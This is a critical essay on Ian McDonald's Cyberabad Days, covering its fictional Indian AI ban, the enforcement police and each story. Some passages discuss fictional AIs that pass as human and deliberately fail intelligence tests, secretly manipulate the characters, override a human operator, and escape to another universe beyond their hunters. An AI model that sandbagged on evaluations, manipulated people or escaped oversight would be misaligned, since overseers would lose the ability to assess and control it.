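# Ian McDonald's Cyberabad Days (2009): the story collection and its treatment of artificial intelligence

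## What is Cyberabad Days, and what are the rules for AI in its world?

*Cyberabad Days* (2009) is a collection of seven science fiction stories by the British writer Ian McDonald. They take place in a mid-21st-century India that has split into rival states, the same setting as his earlier novel *River of Gods* (2004). The law there forbids artificial intelligences above a set level, and a special police force hunts those that exceed it. McDonald spells AI "aeai" and uses the word for everything from household helpers to minds far beyond the human.

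McDonald comes from Manchester, has spent most of his life in or near Belfast, and published his first story in 1982. In *Ian McDonald*, a Lightspeed interview from a few years after the collection, he said that growing up amid Northern Ireland's violence drew him to divided societies, and that living on the edge of things made him look for places outside the West where the future might be happening.

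Pyr published the book in the United States in February 2009, and Gollancz published a British hardcover the same year. Six of the seven stories had already appeared elsewhere. The seventh, "Vishnu at the Cat Circus", is a novella of about 31,000 words that first appeared in the book. Some catalogues get the count wrong. ReadersVibe's *Cyberabad Days* page lists eight stories, which is correct only if the introduction counts as one. In that introduction, *An Introduction to Cyberabad Days*, the British novelist Paul McAuley complains that most science fiction still assumes an American future, and praises McDonald for stories in which people adapt to a conflict instead of winning it.

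| Story, in book order | First published | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| "Sanjeev and Robotwallah" | 2007 | A boy attaches himself to the teenagers who fight India's wars by remote-controlled robot. |
| "Kyle Meets the River" | 2006 | The son of an American consultant discovers how foreign he is in one of the new Indian states. |
| "The Dust Assassin" | 2008 | The heiress of one of two feuding water dynasties grows up hearing that she is a weapon. |
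| "An Eligible Boy" | 2008 | In a Delhi with four men to every woman, a bachelor takes courtship lessons from an aeai. |
| "The Little Goddess" | 2005 | A Nepali girl whom a kingdom once worshipped smuggles aeais inside her skull. |
| "The Djinn's Wife" | 2006 | A Delhi dancer marries an aeai diplomat. |
| "Vishnu at the Cat Circus" | 2009 | A man whose parents had him engineered to age at half speed tells the story of his life. |

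Dan Hartland, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, noticed that the stories follow "a rough internal chronology" and thought the result closer to a story sequence than to an ordinary collection. McDonald published them in a different order. "The Little Goddess" came out first, in 2005, but is fifth in the book, followed by "The Djinn's Wife". Both deal with the signing of the AI ban, so magazine readers encountered the ban before McDonald published anything about the wars that break India apart, which now open the book. The book moves from war to reconstruction, the marriage market, the ban, and finally a novella about people and machines who leave the human condition behind. This order feels like an argument building up, partly because the stories are arranged by when they are set, but only partly, since the novella was also published last.

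Critics have disagreed about whether readers need to read *River of Gods* first. The novel follows the intersecting lives of about ten people, mostly in Varanasi, in August 2047, while each story has a narrower focus. Vector (2006), the critical journal of the British Science Fiction Association, held that neither of the two stories then in print makes full sense without the novel. Hartland thought no prior reading was necessary. Hartland seems to be right about the plots, but Vector has the better case on AI law, because the AIs that most frighten lawmakers drive the novel's plot and play no part in "The Little Goddess".

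### A divided and thirsty country

By its hundredth year of independence, McDonald's India has broken into about a dozen states. The two that matter most here are Awadh, whose capital is Delhi, and Bharat, which the Rana family governs from its capital, Varanasi. The others include Maratha, Karnataka and the United States of Bengal. Nepal is still a separate kingdom.

Awadh and Bharat are close to war over water. In the opening chapter of *River of Gods*, available on the novel's Worlds Without End page, the monsoon has failed for three years, and an Awadhi dam at Kunda Khadar is cutting off what remains of the Ganges before it reaches Varanasi. Street traders there sell drinking water by the cup and sip. Control of water also brings political influence. In "The Little Goddess", a software entrepreneur in Delhi knows that he can't compete for parliament's attention with a family whose dam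 will secure its water for fifty years.

Aeais do much of the work in this world. In *The Little Goddess*, they keep house, watch the weather, give tax advice, plan weddings and control air traffic. People reach them through a "palmer", a glove paired with a hook behind the ear that puts words and pictures directly into the wearer's head. The most famous aeai product is *Town and Country*, a soap opera that aeais generate entirely. Its cast are aeais too, and they have celebrity lives off screen. Ashok, an entrepreneur, reckons that licences for the show bring Bharat a quarter of its foreign exchange. He is a "dataraja", a man who breeds aeais and keeps them in what he calls stables.

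Armed robots guard the Nepali king and back up the police in India. They can behead a person in one stroke, but they are rather stupid. One character explains that the king's machines are clever enough to fly and hunt and not much else. This matters because the law grades machines by intelligence, regardless of how dangerous they are.

### How the law works

Every aeai has a level, a number that is supposed to express how intelligent it is. McDonald's characters and his reviewers also speak of "generations" on the same scale. In "The Little Goddess", a Level 2.6 aeai casts horoscopes, and Ashok calls it "not very smart, really". By his account, an aeai at 2.8 can pass as human 99 percent of the time. Above that, the scale seems to climb much faster. Mark Teppo, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, describes its Generation Three aeais as more than twenty thousand times above the human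 baseline, each of them a worldwide network of nodes acting together. So 0.2 of a point separates a horoscope program from a near-perfect imitation of a person, and another 0.2 separates that imitation from something like a god. No one in "The Little Goddess" tests an aeai to find its level; owners and smugglers just quote the figure.

Reviewers have put the legal limit in different places. FactorDaily puts it at Level 3, and adds that this is where an aeai could pass the Turing test, meaning that a person talking to it could not tell it from a human. Vector puts it at 2.8. The story has two limits, because it has two states with two laws:

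- Awadh signs the Hamilton Acts, the American-backed ban. The word among datarajas is that the Acts outlaw "everything above level 2.5".
- Bharat refuses to sign, but passes a ban of its own on everything above 2.8 and requires a licence for the rest.

Level 3, then, is the name for minds far beyond both limits. FactorDaily's gloss can't be right for this story, because its aeais pass for human well before that level. The figure for Awadh is a little less certain than the one for Bharat, because it is hearsay from Ashok, who has everything to lose, while the narrator states Bharat's rule as fact. Vector also gives 2.8 as the limit in Awadh, but says that such an aeai passes for human 95 percent of the time, not 99. McDonald's numbers may vary slightly from story to story.

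The difference between 2.5 and 2.8 is large in practice. Opinion columnists in Delhi expect the Acts to outlaw any aeai brighter than a langur monkey, though that may be a joke. The horoscope program, at 2.6, would be illegal in Awadh but would need only a licence in Bharat. The same is true of Ashok's best aeais, at 2.75. This is why the smuggling in "The Little Goddess" runs from Delhi to Varanasi.

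The pressure for the Acts comes from Washington. In his BookPage review of the novel *River of Gods*, Gavin Grant attributes the ban to a United Nations decree and says that the American government fears that AIs will outstrip their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. That fear fits the novel, but the decree is hard to reconcile with "The Little Goddess", where the Acts work like a treaty that each state may accept or refuse. The American objection also sounds more religious in the story, where Ashok says that Americans complain of a "mockery of a human soul". He adds that they buy his 2.8s anyway, because nobody else is as good at quantum cryptography.

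Awadh ratifies the Acts in exchange for favoured-nation trading status from the United States, although Ashok is sure it will never sign, since its economy is built on software. The Lok Sabha, the Awadhi parliament, votes at ten in the morning, and the prime minister and the American ambassador announce the trade package at noon the same day. The narrator's rough dates put this around 2045 or 2046, a year or two before the events of the novel.

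Bharat has the opposite interest. It can't give up *Town and Country*, but it doesn't want to anger America, so it settles on the higher limit and the licences. In the story, both limits come out of a bargain about trade, and no one in either state asks at what level an aeai becomes dangerous.

The Krishna Cops enforce the law by hunting illegal aeais and the people who keep or carry them. In Delhi they patrol railway platforms with security robots and guns that can kill both humans and aeais. Bharat has its own Krishna Cops, who watch airports and stations and scan passengers as they leave the trains. The narrator compares the effort to holding back the Ganges with one's fingers. Krishna Cops use software to "excommunicate", or destroy, the illegal aeais they catch. In *River of Gods*, a Krishna Cop named Mr. Nandha carries what Teppo calls a god gun, which holds digital versions of Hindu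 deities. FactorDaily describes these as aeais more powerful than the ones he hunts, and if that is right, the state uses technology that it forbids to everyone else.

### McDonald's idea of an artificial mind

In the Lightspeed interview, McDonald explained where the aeais in *River of Gods* came from, and the same kind of aeais appear in the stories. He had been reading about AI and disliked the usual picture of it as a miniature human in a box that thinks what we think in the way we think it. He argued that human intelligence is a response to the physical and social surroundings in which it evolved. A mind without a body has none of those constraints, so there is little reason to expect it to resemble ours.

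He gave one difference in some detail. A human mind stays in one place, and its information decays with time. A program can move in two ways: somebody can carry the machine it runs on, or it can copy itself to another machine, and then it can go on making copies without end. ("The Little Goddess" takes up the first way quite literally, with the narrator's skull as the machine.)

McDonald based the structure of such a mind on the Hindu pantheon. As he described it, small gods build up into bigger gods, and so on up to the Trimurti, the three great gods. A huge artificial intelligence might likewise consist of thousands of smaller ones, "none of which were totally conscious that they were part of a bigger consciousness". He said that the idea pleased him aesthetically and that he liked having a non-Western model, but he did not offer it as a forecast.

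He also did not apply it to the Hamilton Acts, so what follows is an inference from his remarks. A law that gives each aeai one level has to assume that there is such a thing as one aeai. Copying complicates that assumption. If the Krishna Cops excommunicate a program that has three copies elsewhere, it isn't clear that they have destroyed more than one running copy. And when Ashok loads five aeais into his courier at once, he tells her that they are overlays and will share core code. To apply the Acts, someone would have to decide whether those are five aeais, each with its own level, or one with a higher level than any of the five, and no one in the story has an answer.

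Composite minds are a harder problem for the law. If a thousand aeais, each under the limit, together made up a mind far above it, an inspector who examined them one by one would pass them all. Questioning them wouldn't help, because in McDonald's model the parts don't know what they belong to. Something close to this happens in *River of Gods* with *Town and Country*, the show for which Bharat wrote its softer law. Vector recalls that the show and its whole cast turn out to be parts of a superintelligent aeai, which uses the show to study how humans make stories of their lives.

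A law that graded whole networks instead of single programs might solve this problem, but it would be hard to decide where one network stops and the next begins, because the aeais in these stories share code, lend each other parts and cross borders inside people's heads.

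## What does the AI ban do to the people and machines who live under it?

A law that grades aeais by number can seem more or less sensible depending on which aeai a person lives with. The companions in four of the stories are very different: a war robot with hardly any intelligence, a dating coach, a set of professional specialists housed in a young woman's skull, and an aeai husband.

### Machines that trouble nobody in parliament

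"Sanjeev and Robotwallah" takes place during the wars in which the Indian states break apart. The robotwallahs are teenagers who fight those wars by commanding robots from a distance, and Sanjeev, a younger boy who worships them, makes himself useful to stay near them. The teenagers supply the tactics, while Level 1.2 aeais handle the robots' routine functions.

That is far below even the horoscope program's 2.6. But when Sanjeev links himself to a robot and begins to wonder whether the war is real, the onboard aeai takes back control. It does this because a robot in battle can't wait for a daydreaming operator, not because it is rebelling. Still, an armed machine has stopped taking orders from a human just as he began to doubt what he was doing. Neither Awadh's limit nor Bharat's would restrict a machine like this.

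"An Eligible Boy" is a comedy about Jasbir, a Delhi bachelor. According to Gizmodo's *Cyberabad Days Blasts Into India's High Tech Future*, he gets help from his roommate, who programs aeais. The help is a coach assembled from soap-opera characters, which teaches Jasbir how to behave around women but also has plans of its own.

The Hamilton Acts don't regulate an aeai's plans, so one well under the intelligence limit could still be working for somebody other than its user, or for itself. Jasbir would struggle to tell, because good advice looks the same whoever it is meant to benefit.

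### "The Little Goddess": a courier with room in her head

The unnamed narrator of "The Little Goddess" comes from a roadside village in Nepal. At about five she becomes the Kumari, a girl in whom the goddess Taleju is supposed to live until the girl first bleeds. To choose her, priests shut ten candidates in a hall and frighten them with masked dancers, freshly severed buffalo heads and the beheading of a goat. The others cry and are led away, but she thinks the goat is funny.

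She was already like this at three, when her uncle was pushing her across a ravine in a cage slung from a cable. He had some kind of stroke, lost his grip and fell to his death. Her parents found her smiling in the cage and concluded that she was destined to be a goddess. Years later Ashok tells her instead that she has a dissociative disorder, in which she splits herself into "me and other" and the fear and pain go to the other.

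Her divinity ends when she is twelve. One of her two guardians catches her with a palmer and stamps on its earhook as the girl dives to save it. The guardian's heel bursts her fingertip, and a Kumari stops being a goddess once she bleeds. Her village shuns her as bad luck. At fourteen she goes with a bride buyer to a marriage agency in Delhi, where she meets the dataraja Ashok. After almost two years she marries a Brahmin, one of the engineered children of the rich, who is twenty but has the body of a ten-year-old. She runs away on the wedding night and messages Ashok for help.

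Ashok offers her a job instead of a home, because her husband's family has more influence in parliament than he does and he can't risk offending them. She would carry aeais to Varanasi inside her head, where no Krishna Cop can find them. She has just begged him to make her whole, and he has told her that there are no disorders, only adaptive behaviours. Perhaps he believes it, but he needs a courier who can bear another mind inside her own, and a cure would make her unfit for the work. She sees this in the end, when she calls him a saviour who had only ever wanted her for her sickness.

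She smuggles aeais in protein processors implanted in her brain. Two men open her skull on a converted gas carrier moored outside territorial waters off Kerala, and robots smaller than spiders thread the processors through her brain, where only the highest-resolution scans can detect them. Most of the ship's other business is for Western militaries, even though Washington is pressing the ban on everyone else. After she has healed for six weeks, Ashok touches his palmer to her forehead in Delhi and loads an aeai. She travels to Varanasi as one more girl looking for a husband, and a young woman who works for Ashok touches her forehead again and takes the aeai out.

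Her first cargo is the horoscope program. She asks it who it is, but it can't answer, because "it was not a sentience". She spends the night reading lives in the stars, and by the next day she can't tell where the aeai ends and she begins. When the agent removes it, she feels that she has been holy and is now just meat. On later trips she becomes an accountant, a tax consultant, an air traffic controller and a machine-soldier, and each time the agent removes that part of her.

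Enforcement tightens around her. Krishna Cops appear on the platforms in Delhi, so Ashok varies her route, using flights, country buses and chauffeured cars. Then they appear in Bharat too. At Varanasi airport they pick out a nervous young man carrying a couple of 2.85 aeais on a palmer, which exceed even Bharat's limit, and they draw their guns when he runs. She keeps her head down, and the hall goes silent behind her. Back in Delhi, people say that the government will monitor palmer files and that children's aeai toys are now illegal.

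Ashok wants one final run, with five aeais at once. She asks three times whether it is safe. He first says that this will be the last job, then that the aeais share core code, and finally he nods.

The five are a medic, a nutritionist, an architectural renderer, a biochip designer and an engineer used to running a repair shop full of robots. They have names from Hindu myth, and each interprets everything she looks at. When she looks at Ashok, the medic reports his low blood sugar and the biochip designer identifies the storage arrays he is leaning on. It takes her all day to pull herself together, and she then tells him "We're ready" before correcting it to "I'm ready."

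The narrator reaches Varanasi on the morning of the vote in Delhi, and the Krishna Cops are scanning every passenger who leaves the platform. Maya, the renderer, once drew the station and remembers a drain under it, so the narrator escapes by crawling through sewage. When she reaches the street where she is to meet the agent, the police are already breaking down the door. The agent flees through a window, but a police robot catches her and cuts off her head. On television the narrator sees officers pushing Ashok into a car. The newsreader presents the Varanasi arrests as a gesture of friendship between the two states.

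No one is left to take the aeais out. She empties Ashok's account, evades the hunter aeais looking for her, and takes buses home to Nepal. An official waves her out of Bharat without looking at her identity card. When a baby screams on the last bus, the medic gets her out of her seat. The medic and the nutritionist recognise coeliac disease and tell the mother to feed the child rice instead of bread. Farther up, the engineer smells a burning alternator and disconnects it with a borrowed wrench. On the pass above Kathmandu, she decides to live in the mountains, where people can bring her broken machines and sick children. She thinks this will be "a little divinity", and that she won't be lonely, "not with a houseful of demons". The story ends while she is still running along a line of trucks, trying to get a lift, so this life is still only a hope.

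Vector held that the story is mainly about the difference between disorder and adaptation. That seems true of the ending, though the idea comes from Ashok, who had his own motive for saying it. The protagonist does adapt, but only after she loses the man who was using her adaptation.

The crackdown is also strange because the five outlawed aeais help a baby and save a bus, while the machine that kills a fleeing young woman is one of the stupid, legal ones. A defender of the Acts could fairly reply that Ashok chose his cargo for its commercial value, and that the narrator had carried machine-soldiers on earlier trips without asking what anyone wanted them for.

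### "The Djinn's Wife": a husband made of software

A djinn is an unseen spirit of Muslim tradition that can meddle in human lives. McDonald's djinn is A.J. Rao, an aeai (artificial intelligence) who works as a diplomat and acts in the soap opera *Town and Country*. Esha, a Delhi dancer, marries him. The narrator, born in Ladakh to a mother from Delhi, says the story comes out like a Sufi legend or a television soap because that is how Delhi seems from a distance.

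At first the story follows the usual course of a romance. The two meet, he courts her, and they have the wedding of the season. An elderly relative objects that marrying an aeai is "like marrying a Muslim, or even a Christian", and adds that Rao is "not a real person". The comparison undermines the objection, since Muslims and Christians are real people. The relative is trying to apply old reasons for disliking a bridegroom to a new kind of bridegroom.

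Rao has no body, but he can reach all of Esha's senses through her earhook, and the couple learn to make love "in unorthodox fashion", as Vector puts it. This is the sweetest part of the marriage, but it should also worry the reader most, because Rao can reach into his wife's brain and get into every networked device around her.

The Krishna Cops approach Esha because she is closer to an aeai of Rao's kind than any policeman is likely to get, and she now has secrets that her aeai husband might want to know. Rao becomes jealous, and no court in Delhi could order him to stay away from her, nor could any prison hold him. A woman with a jealous human husband can change the locks or move to another district. Esha could take off the hook to shut Rao out of her senses, but she would still be living among devices that he can enter.

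Then Awadh moves to sign the Hamilton Acts, and Rao becomes a rogue. A government normally expels a foreign diplomat it no longer wants, but an aeai above the limit faces excommunication, even if he was welcome in high society a week earlier. The couple are driven apart while the two states are close to a war over water. Vector puts part of the blame on a resistance to change, and contrasts Esha with the little goddess, who survives because she lets the aeais in. This is a little hard on Esha, who had good reason to want privacy from her husband, whereas the little goddess was never threatened by her aeais.

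Esha's marriage to Rao is the best evidence in these four stories that the lawmakers have a point. Rao could be a danger to her without being wicked, because even an ordinary failing such as jealousy is dangerous when combined with abilities that no human husband has ever had. He is already inside the house before he shows that failing, so a law that applied only after he committed an offence would come too late for her.

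Awadh could have kept aeais out of people's brains and homes without limiting their intelligence. That narrower law might have been better, but I doubt it would be enough, in the stories or as real policy. The horoscope program had access to a young woman's brain for a whole night and wanted only to look at the stars, but the same access is far more dangerous when the aeai can understand a marriage.

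### Closing one border at a time

Ashok's business exists because the two states set different limits on AI. McDonald doesn't give the levels of the five AIs on the last run, but if they were no more intelligent than Ashok's others, the narrator was risking her life to move AIs that would have needed only paperwork at their destination.

Bharat's more lenient law undermines Awadh's ban for a season. But Bharat wants to stay on good terms with America and, for the moment, with Awadh, so its police turn out in force on the morning of the Awadhi vote. Because Bharat can enforce the stricter law when it has something to gain, the ban is more effective than it looks on paper, and less predictable for anyone caught under it. The narrator escapes by leaving India altogether, through a small border post she picks because it is out of the way.

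Demand doesn't drop when the law changes. On the last morning, every second passenger on the Varanasi platform looks like a smuggler to the courier. Even Americans buy from Ashok, and the people in these stories want aeais for reasons a law can't do much about: Jasbir is lonely, Esha is in love, and half of Delhi follows the soap. The police catch the nervous boy with a palmer, the agent and finally Ashok, but the courier, who has the most expensive equipment, escapes. This suggests that enforcement at this level mainly removes amateurs and people too slow to escape.

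Copying should make the ban much harder for the police to enforce, but the smugglers make oddly little use of it. In "The Little Goddess", a courier carries aeais in her head from Delhi to Varanasi as if they were physical goods. McDonald never explains why Ashok doesn't send copies over the network instead. Perhaps the authorities are watching it, or perhaps the plot needs her to make the journey by train.

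The problem is sharper with Rao because he already holds two jobs, and a program need not do both from one place. If the Krishna Cops destroyed the Rao running in Delhi while another kept running in Varanasi, Awadh might consider the case closed, but it would be much less clear whether Esha was a widow.

### Does anyone live in there?

Excommunicating an aeai is more like an execution than like deleting a file if the aeai has experiences. McDonald leaves open whether aeais have experiences in both of the longer stories.

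In "The Little Goddess", all the evidence of the aeais' sentience comes from one girl, a former goddess. She is sure that the horoscope program isn't sentient, and equally sure that the final five are "surprised to discover each other" and understand, as she does, that no Indian state will give them a home. The aeais may really differ in this way, but she heard demons on the mountain long before anyone put a processor in her head, and she already called herself "we" as a goddess. Readers can therefore see the five as people or as very good software to which a lonely girl has given voices.

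Enforcing the law would certainly hurt her. Once the aeais have merged with her, the Krishna Cops can't remove them without cutting into her brain, and at the station the biochip designer shows her what that would involve.

Rao looks like the stronger case because he loves and is jealous, and jealousy seems a strange thing to build into a diplomat. But he also acts in a soap opera, where performing jealousy is part of the job, and the narrator tells the story of the marriage as a soap. *River of Gods* adds another doubt, since in that novel the soap's whole cast turns out to be part of a single superintelligent aeai. Vector therefore leaves open how much of Esha's romance was stage-managed. If all of it was, Rao's feelings might belong to nobody, or to something much larger than Rao.

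An aeai's level can't show whether it is a person, because a person and a superb imitation of one would both pass as human. But the question deserves to be taken more seriously at higher levels. Deleting a robot controller at level 1.2 need not worry anyone, while the aeais above the legal limit, which the Krishna Cops destroy, are the most likely to be people.

That could be an argument for an early ban, because a state that never allowed such minds to be made would never have to decide whether killing one is murder. But by the time Awadh signs the ban, they already have jobs and fans, and one has a wife.

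## How does the last novella move from banned machines to a posthuman world?

"Vishnu at the Cat Circus" covers far more time than the other six stories. It starts during the wars that break India apart, passes through the events of *River of Gods*, and ends in a posthuman world, where some people's minds exceed human limits. Vishnu, a Brahmin, tells his own story, whereas "The Little Goddess" presents an engineered Brahmin as a husband to run away from.

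### A circus on a sandbank

In the first chapter, available on Worlds Without End's *Vishnu at the Cat Circus* page, Vishnu travels down the Ganges by boat with a troupe of street cats. He stole them from rubbish dumps and balconies and named them after the avatars of the god Vishnu, the forms the god takes on earth. The cats only run in a circle, nose to tail. He admits this isn't much of a show, so he also offers the story of his life.

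He has stopped at Chunar, a town upriver from Varanasi that drought and war have emptied. Sand is piled against the houses and abandoned cars. He has spent the evening walking the streets with a drum and a bicycle bell, partly to advertise the circus and partly so that anyone with a gun can hear that he is poor and harmless. He smells cooking, but whoever is doing it hides when he turns round. He may not have an audience. He talks to someone he calls "Brother", and *Vishnu at the Cat Circus* (2010), a review on the blog Scientifically Bookish, treats this listener as hypothetical.

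From the old fort, Vishnu can see the Jyotirlinga, a tower of light that rises from Varanasi "all the way into another universe". He has an appointment at its foot with his elder brother, Shiv. He calls Shiv a household name and the "inadvertent harbinger" of the Age of Kali, which in Hindu tradition is the last and worst of four ages. The age ends when Kalki, the final avatar of the god Vishnu, defeats the demon Kali. One of the cats is named Kalki, but Vishnu thinks the job is too big for a cat. He sounds as if he is joking when he says he will do it himself, but he really is on his way.

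### Designed to be a god

Vishnu's father, Tushar, designed video games until the government in Delhi drafted him to look after a squad of reconnaissance robots. Much of the work was rescuing them when they got stuck running in little circles, which Vishnu now trains cats to do. Vishnu's mother was a doctor at the field hospital. One night, hackers fighting for the new state of Bharat took control of the robots and set them on the hospital. She and Tushar hid under a desk until the Ganges flooded the camp and shorted out the machines. Then they floated away on the desk, and they fell in love that night. Vishnu adds, "Or so our family story went", and the same doubt applies to everything else he says.

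The couple named their three children after gods: Shiv, Vishnu and a daughter, Sarasvati. Shiv was brilliant without any engineering, but his parents had Vishnu designed. Vishnu says he was "the best born and therein lies the trouble of it". According to Scientifically Bookish, the brothers' rivalry almost turns deadly.

*Review of Cyberabad Days by Ian McDonald (2013)*, a post on the blog Speculiction, says Brahmins have twice the normal lifespan, intelligence and memory. A reader's account of *River of Gods* on LibraryCat adds immunity to many degenerative diseases. Brahmins live longer because they age at half the normal rate, even in childhood, so a Brahmin won't look eighteen until he is thirty-six. Vector's review of the collection mistakenly says they age twice as fast. Hartland calls slow ageing a "dubious gift". Vishnu is so used to it that, in the middle of an anecdote, he starts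 to say that something happened when he was young and changes it to when he was small.

His mind matures faster than his body. According to another blog review, *2010 Hugo nominee, novella* (2010), he is sexually confused and has not reached puberty in his teens, he has influence but is still an adolescent in his twenties, and technology has made him obsolete before he is physically an adult.

Both brothers reach the top, Shiv in business and Vishnu in politics. Vector says Vishnu stands out for his ability to see "the connectedness of things". Few of the politicians who settled the Hamilton Acts in a morning would have had that ability, but it doesn't save his career. By the time he tells his story, he is begging for rupees on a riverbank, and Shiv, his unengineered brother, has changed the world.

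### Where the aeais went

The first stage of that change comes at the end of *River of Gods*. The Generation Three aeais, which the Krishna Cops most want to destroy, are trying to escape. Teppo describes them as gods in search of their own salvation. In Varanasi, a company called Ray Power has built a particle collider to draw energy from other universes, with help from an investment firm that is a front for the aeais. They use the collider to leave for a universe where no Krishna Cop can follow, and the Jyotirlinga marks the way they went.

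They don't ask the people of Varanasi first. The blog review *2004 BSFA* (2011) notes hints in the novel that powerful aeais have been manipulating all of the main characters. This makes it easier to sympathise with Mr. Nandha, the Krishna Cop with the god gun. Teppo faults him for seeing the fugitive he is hunting only as a threat and missing what is sacred about it. But a mind that can steer a city's politicians, scientists and journalists without their knowledge is a threat, even if it is also sacred.

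McDonald took the name of the tower from a myth in which Shiva appears as an endless pillar of light. Brahma flies up to look for the top, and Vishnu digs down to look for the bottom. Neither succeeds, and in the best-known version only Vishnu admits it. McDonald's Vishnu is also heading for the foot of a pillar of light, where a man named after Shiva is waiting. If the story follows the myth, Vishnu will fail, though he may admit it.

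### Dust, devas and customers

By the time Vishnu tells his story, the network has moved from earhooks into the air. It consists of i-Dust, computing machinery as fine as dust, and the minds in it are called devas, after the Hindu gods. Vishnu has disconnected himself from this "deva-net", but at Chunar he can "almost smell the devas swirling". Shimmering robots that keep changing shape have replaced the clumsy ones his father repaired.

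Shiv's role is to open this world to paying customers. According to Randy Stafford, a LibraryThing reviewer, the Indian middle class hopes to become immortal by uploading, or transferring their minds into computers, and pushes the poor aside to do it. Uploading is limited by the vast amount of storage that so many minds need, which Stafford compares to the water shortage in physical India.

The comparison makes Shiv's product look rather frightening. If Awadh dams the Ganges, the people of Varanasi can still move away or dig wells, but someone who exists only in storage depends completely on whoever controls it. An immortal customer also never frees up space, so the network has to keep growing or turn people away. Shiv is due to meet Vishnu beside an opening into another universe, which may be the only place with enough room.

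It also isn't clear that the customers survive. Teppo quotes an aeai in *River of Gods* that tells the journalist Najia Askarzadah "I am made of memory" and asks how that makes it any different from her. If there is no difference, a woman whose memories are all in the dust is still alive, but if a person is more than memory, Shiv could be selling expensive copies of dead people. Vishnu, who has known Shiv all his life, says of him, "I cannot imagine what he has become."

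The people left outside hide in doorways in Chunar, where water is short and assault rifles are plentiful. The other Brahmins are outside too. Tammy Moore writes in *Ian McDonald's Cyberabad Days*, a review for Green Man Review, that the next stage of evolution has left them behind. Sarasvati is dead. In a LibraryThing review, Alex Dally MacFarlane says that Sarasvati's own choices lead to her death, and objects that McDonald makes the one woman in the collection who lives outside other people's schemes a side character and kills her off.

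### What became of the ban?

The Hamilton Acts separated humans from machines and had police watch the machines. Shiv works from the human side. He doesn't need to breed illegal aeais, as Ashok did in "The Little Goddess", because his customers turn themselves into something the lawmakers hadn't thought of. This makes the novella a sharp response to the earlier stories, but humans cause only part of the change, since the aeais opened the tower first, while they were still illegal.

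The ban worked in one sense, because the minds far above human level that its supporters wanted to be rid of are gone. But the Krishna Cops didn't destroy them, and hunting them gave them a good reason to build a way out. The test was also weak, because aeais above 2.5, as the reader on LibraryCat notes, are clever enough to pass as human and to know when they should fail. An inspector who relied on such a test would catch only the aeais that didn't realise they should fail it.

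Enforcement has also collapsed, at least around Chunar. The Krishna Cops once scanned every passenger at the station a little way downriver, but now devas drift past on the wind and no one is there to scan them.

The deeper problem is that the law no longer fits the world it is meant to govern. An uploaded person runs on machinery, as an aeai does, and must be at least good enough to pass as human, which by Ashok's reckoning takes a level of about 2.8. If the Krishna Cops graded an uploaded accountant like any other program, he would be illegal in Awadh and right on the limit in Bharat. To be consistent, they would have to excommunicate him, which no government would find easy, especially if his family were prosperous voters who had wanted him uploaded. McDonald doesn't spell this out, but it follows from his rules. The ban is therefore better described as irrelevant than defeated, because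 a parliament could keep all of it in force and still have no useful guidance on how to treat Shiv.

### What each way out costs

Engineered genes give Vishnu health, a powerful mind and perhaps a century and a half of life, but they also fix his abilities before he is born. His parents bought the best design on the market, and it was out of date before his voice broke. Because the world keeps changing, his doubled lifespan gives him twice as long to live with outdated abilities.

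The aeais do better. They escape people who want to kill them and no longer have to pretend to be stupid. But they also lose something, because a universe of their own, though safe, might have nobody in it to surprise them. In a passage that Teppo quotes from *River of Gods*, an aeai explores Najia's childhood out of curiosity, because it wants something "it could believe it had not made up itself".

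Merging with the network offers the most, since it promises to defeat death and doesn't require special genes, but it also does the most damage to people who never chose it. Scientifically Bookish takes the main theme to be that progress widens the gap between rich and poor, and that the poor may not be able to do anything about it. The goddess with five aeais in her head had also merged with machines, but the first people to benefit were strangers on a bus. Shiv's customers take up room and give nothing back to Chunar. It therefore matters a great deal who bears the losses and is left with the sand, and crossing the line between human and machine doesn't seem to be the problem by itself.

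Reviewers disagree about how gloomy the novella is. *2004 BSFA* counts it as evidence that McDonald is an optimist about the future, while Scientifically Bookish calls it a dark but funny set of predictions. The optimistic reading depends on focusing on the tower, but Vishnu spends the evening looking at the town.

### A last battle that doesn't arrive

Vishnu decides to go on to Varanasi and face his brother, Shiv. Moore writes that he must be "both preserver and destroyer" if India is to have any chance of surviving. In Hinduism, Vishnu is the preserver and Shiva the destroyer, so the brothers have in a sense changed places. Shiv has made a new world, and Vishnu has to undo at least part of it to save what remains of the old one.

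McDonald ends the novella before the outcome. Scientifically Bookish points out that Vishnu promises his listener a great confrontation and a villain who takes a long time to die, but neither appears. The story offers despair and the hope of a partial solution. Near the end Vishnu, who was designed to be a god, also gives up the idea that the story needs one great hero. He says everyone is the hero of their own life, and so India has "a billion and a half heroes". That generous view makes a duel between two brothers seem a poor way to settle everyone's future.

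The novella reminded Jack Deighton, in *Archives » Ian McDonald*, of *Midnight's Children*, Salman Rushdie's novel about a man whose life is tied to the history of independent India. Vector's reviewer similarly reads the novella as being about "the act of storying a future", in which someone steps back and tries to make sense of the whole. Vishnu's engineered gift for connections gives him a view that the characters in *River of Gods* never get, and he passes it on. The reviewer felt "just a little pandered-to" because the novella explains so much that McDonald elsewhere leaves readers to work out, including what happens after *River of Gods*, but forgives this in a farewell to so rich a setting.

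The LibraryThing reader DRFP is less forgiving, and thinks McDonald should have either given the years after *River of Gods* their own story or left them out. That is a fair complaint about the pace. An upheaval this large could fill a novel, and the novella passes over Shiv's customers especially quickly. But Vishnu has good reasons to explain too much. He is a showman with a weak act, and seeing the big picture is the only thing he was built for that he can still do. He also doesn't see all of it. He is cut off from the deva-net and can only guess at what his brother is now, which is the most important part of the future he describes.

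## How was the book received, and what did it win?

Most of the prizes associated with *Cyberabad Days* went to individual stories. Only "The Djinn's Wife" won outright, two years before the book came out. The book itself received a runner-up prize.

| Work | Award | Result | Winner, where McDonald lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Little Goddess" | Hugo, best novella, 2006 | Finalist | Connie Willis, "Inside Job" |
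| "The Djinn's Wife" | British Science Fiction Association (BSFA) Award, best short fiction of 2006 | Won | – |
| "The Djinn's Wife" | Hugo, best novelette, 2007 | Won | – |
| "The Djinn's Wife" | British Fantasy Award, best novella, 2007 | Nominee | Paul Finch, "Kid" |
| "Vishnu at the Cat Circus" | Hugo, best novella, 2010 | Finalist | Charles Stross, "Palimpsest" |
| *Cyberabad Days* | Philip K. Dick Award, 2010 | Special citation | C. L. Anderson, *Bitter Angels* |

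Members of the BSFA vote for its award. SFScope's *British Science Fiction Award winners announced* (2007) dates the presentation to 7 April 2007. McDonald beat stories by Elizabeth Bear, Margo Lanagan, Alastair Reynolds and Benjamin Rosenbaum, according to Fantastic Fiction's *BSFA Award for Best Short Fiction*.

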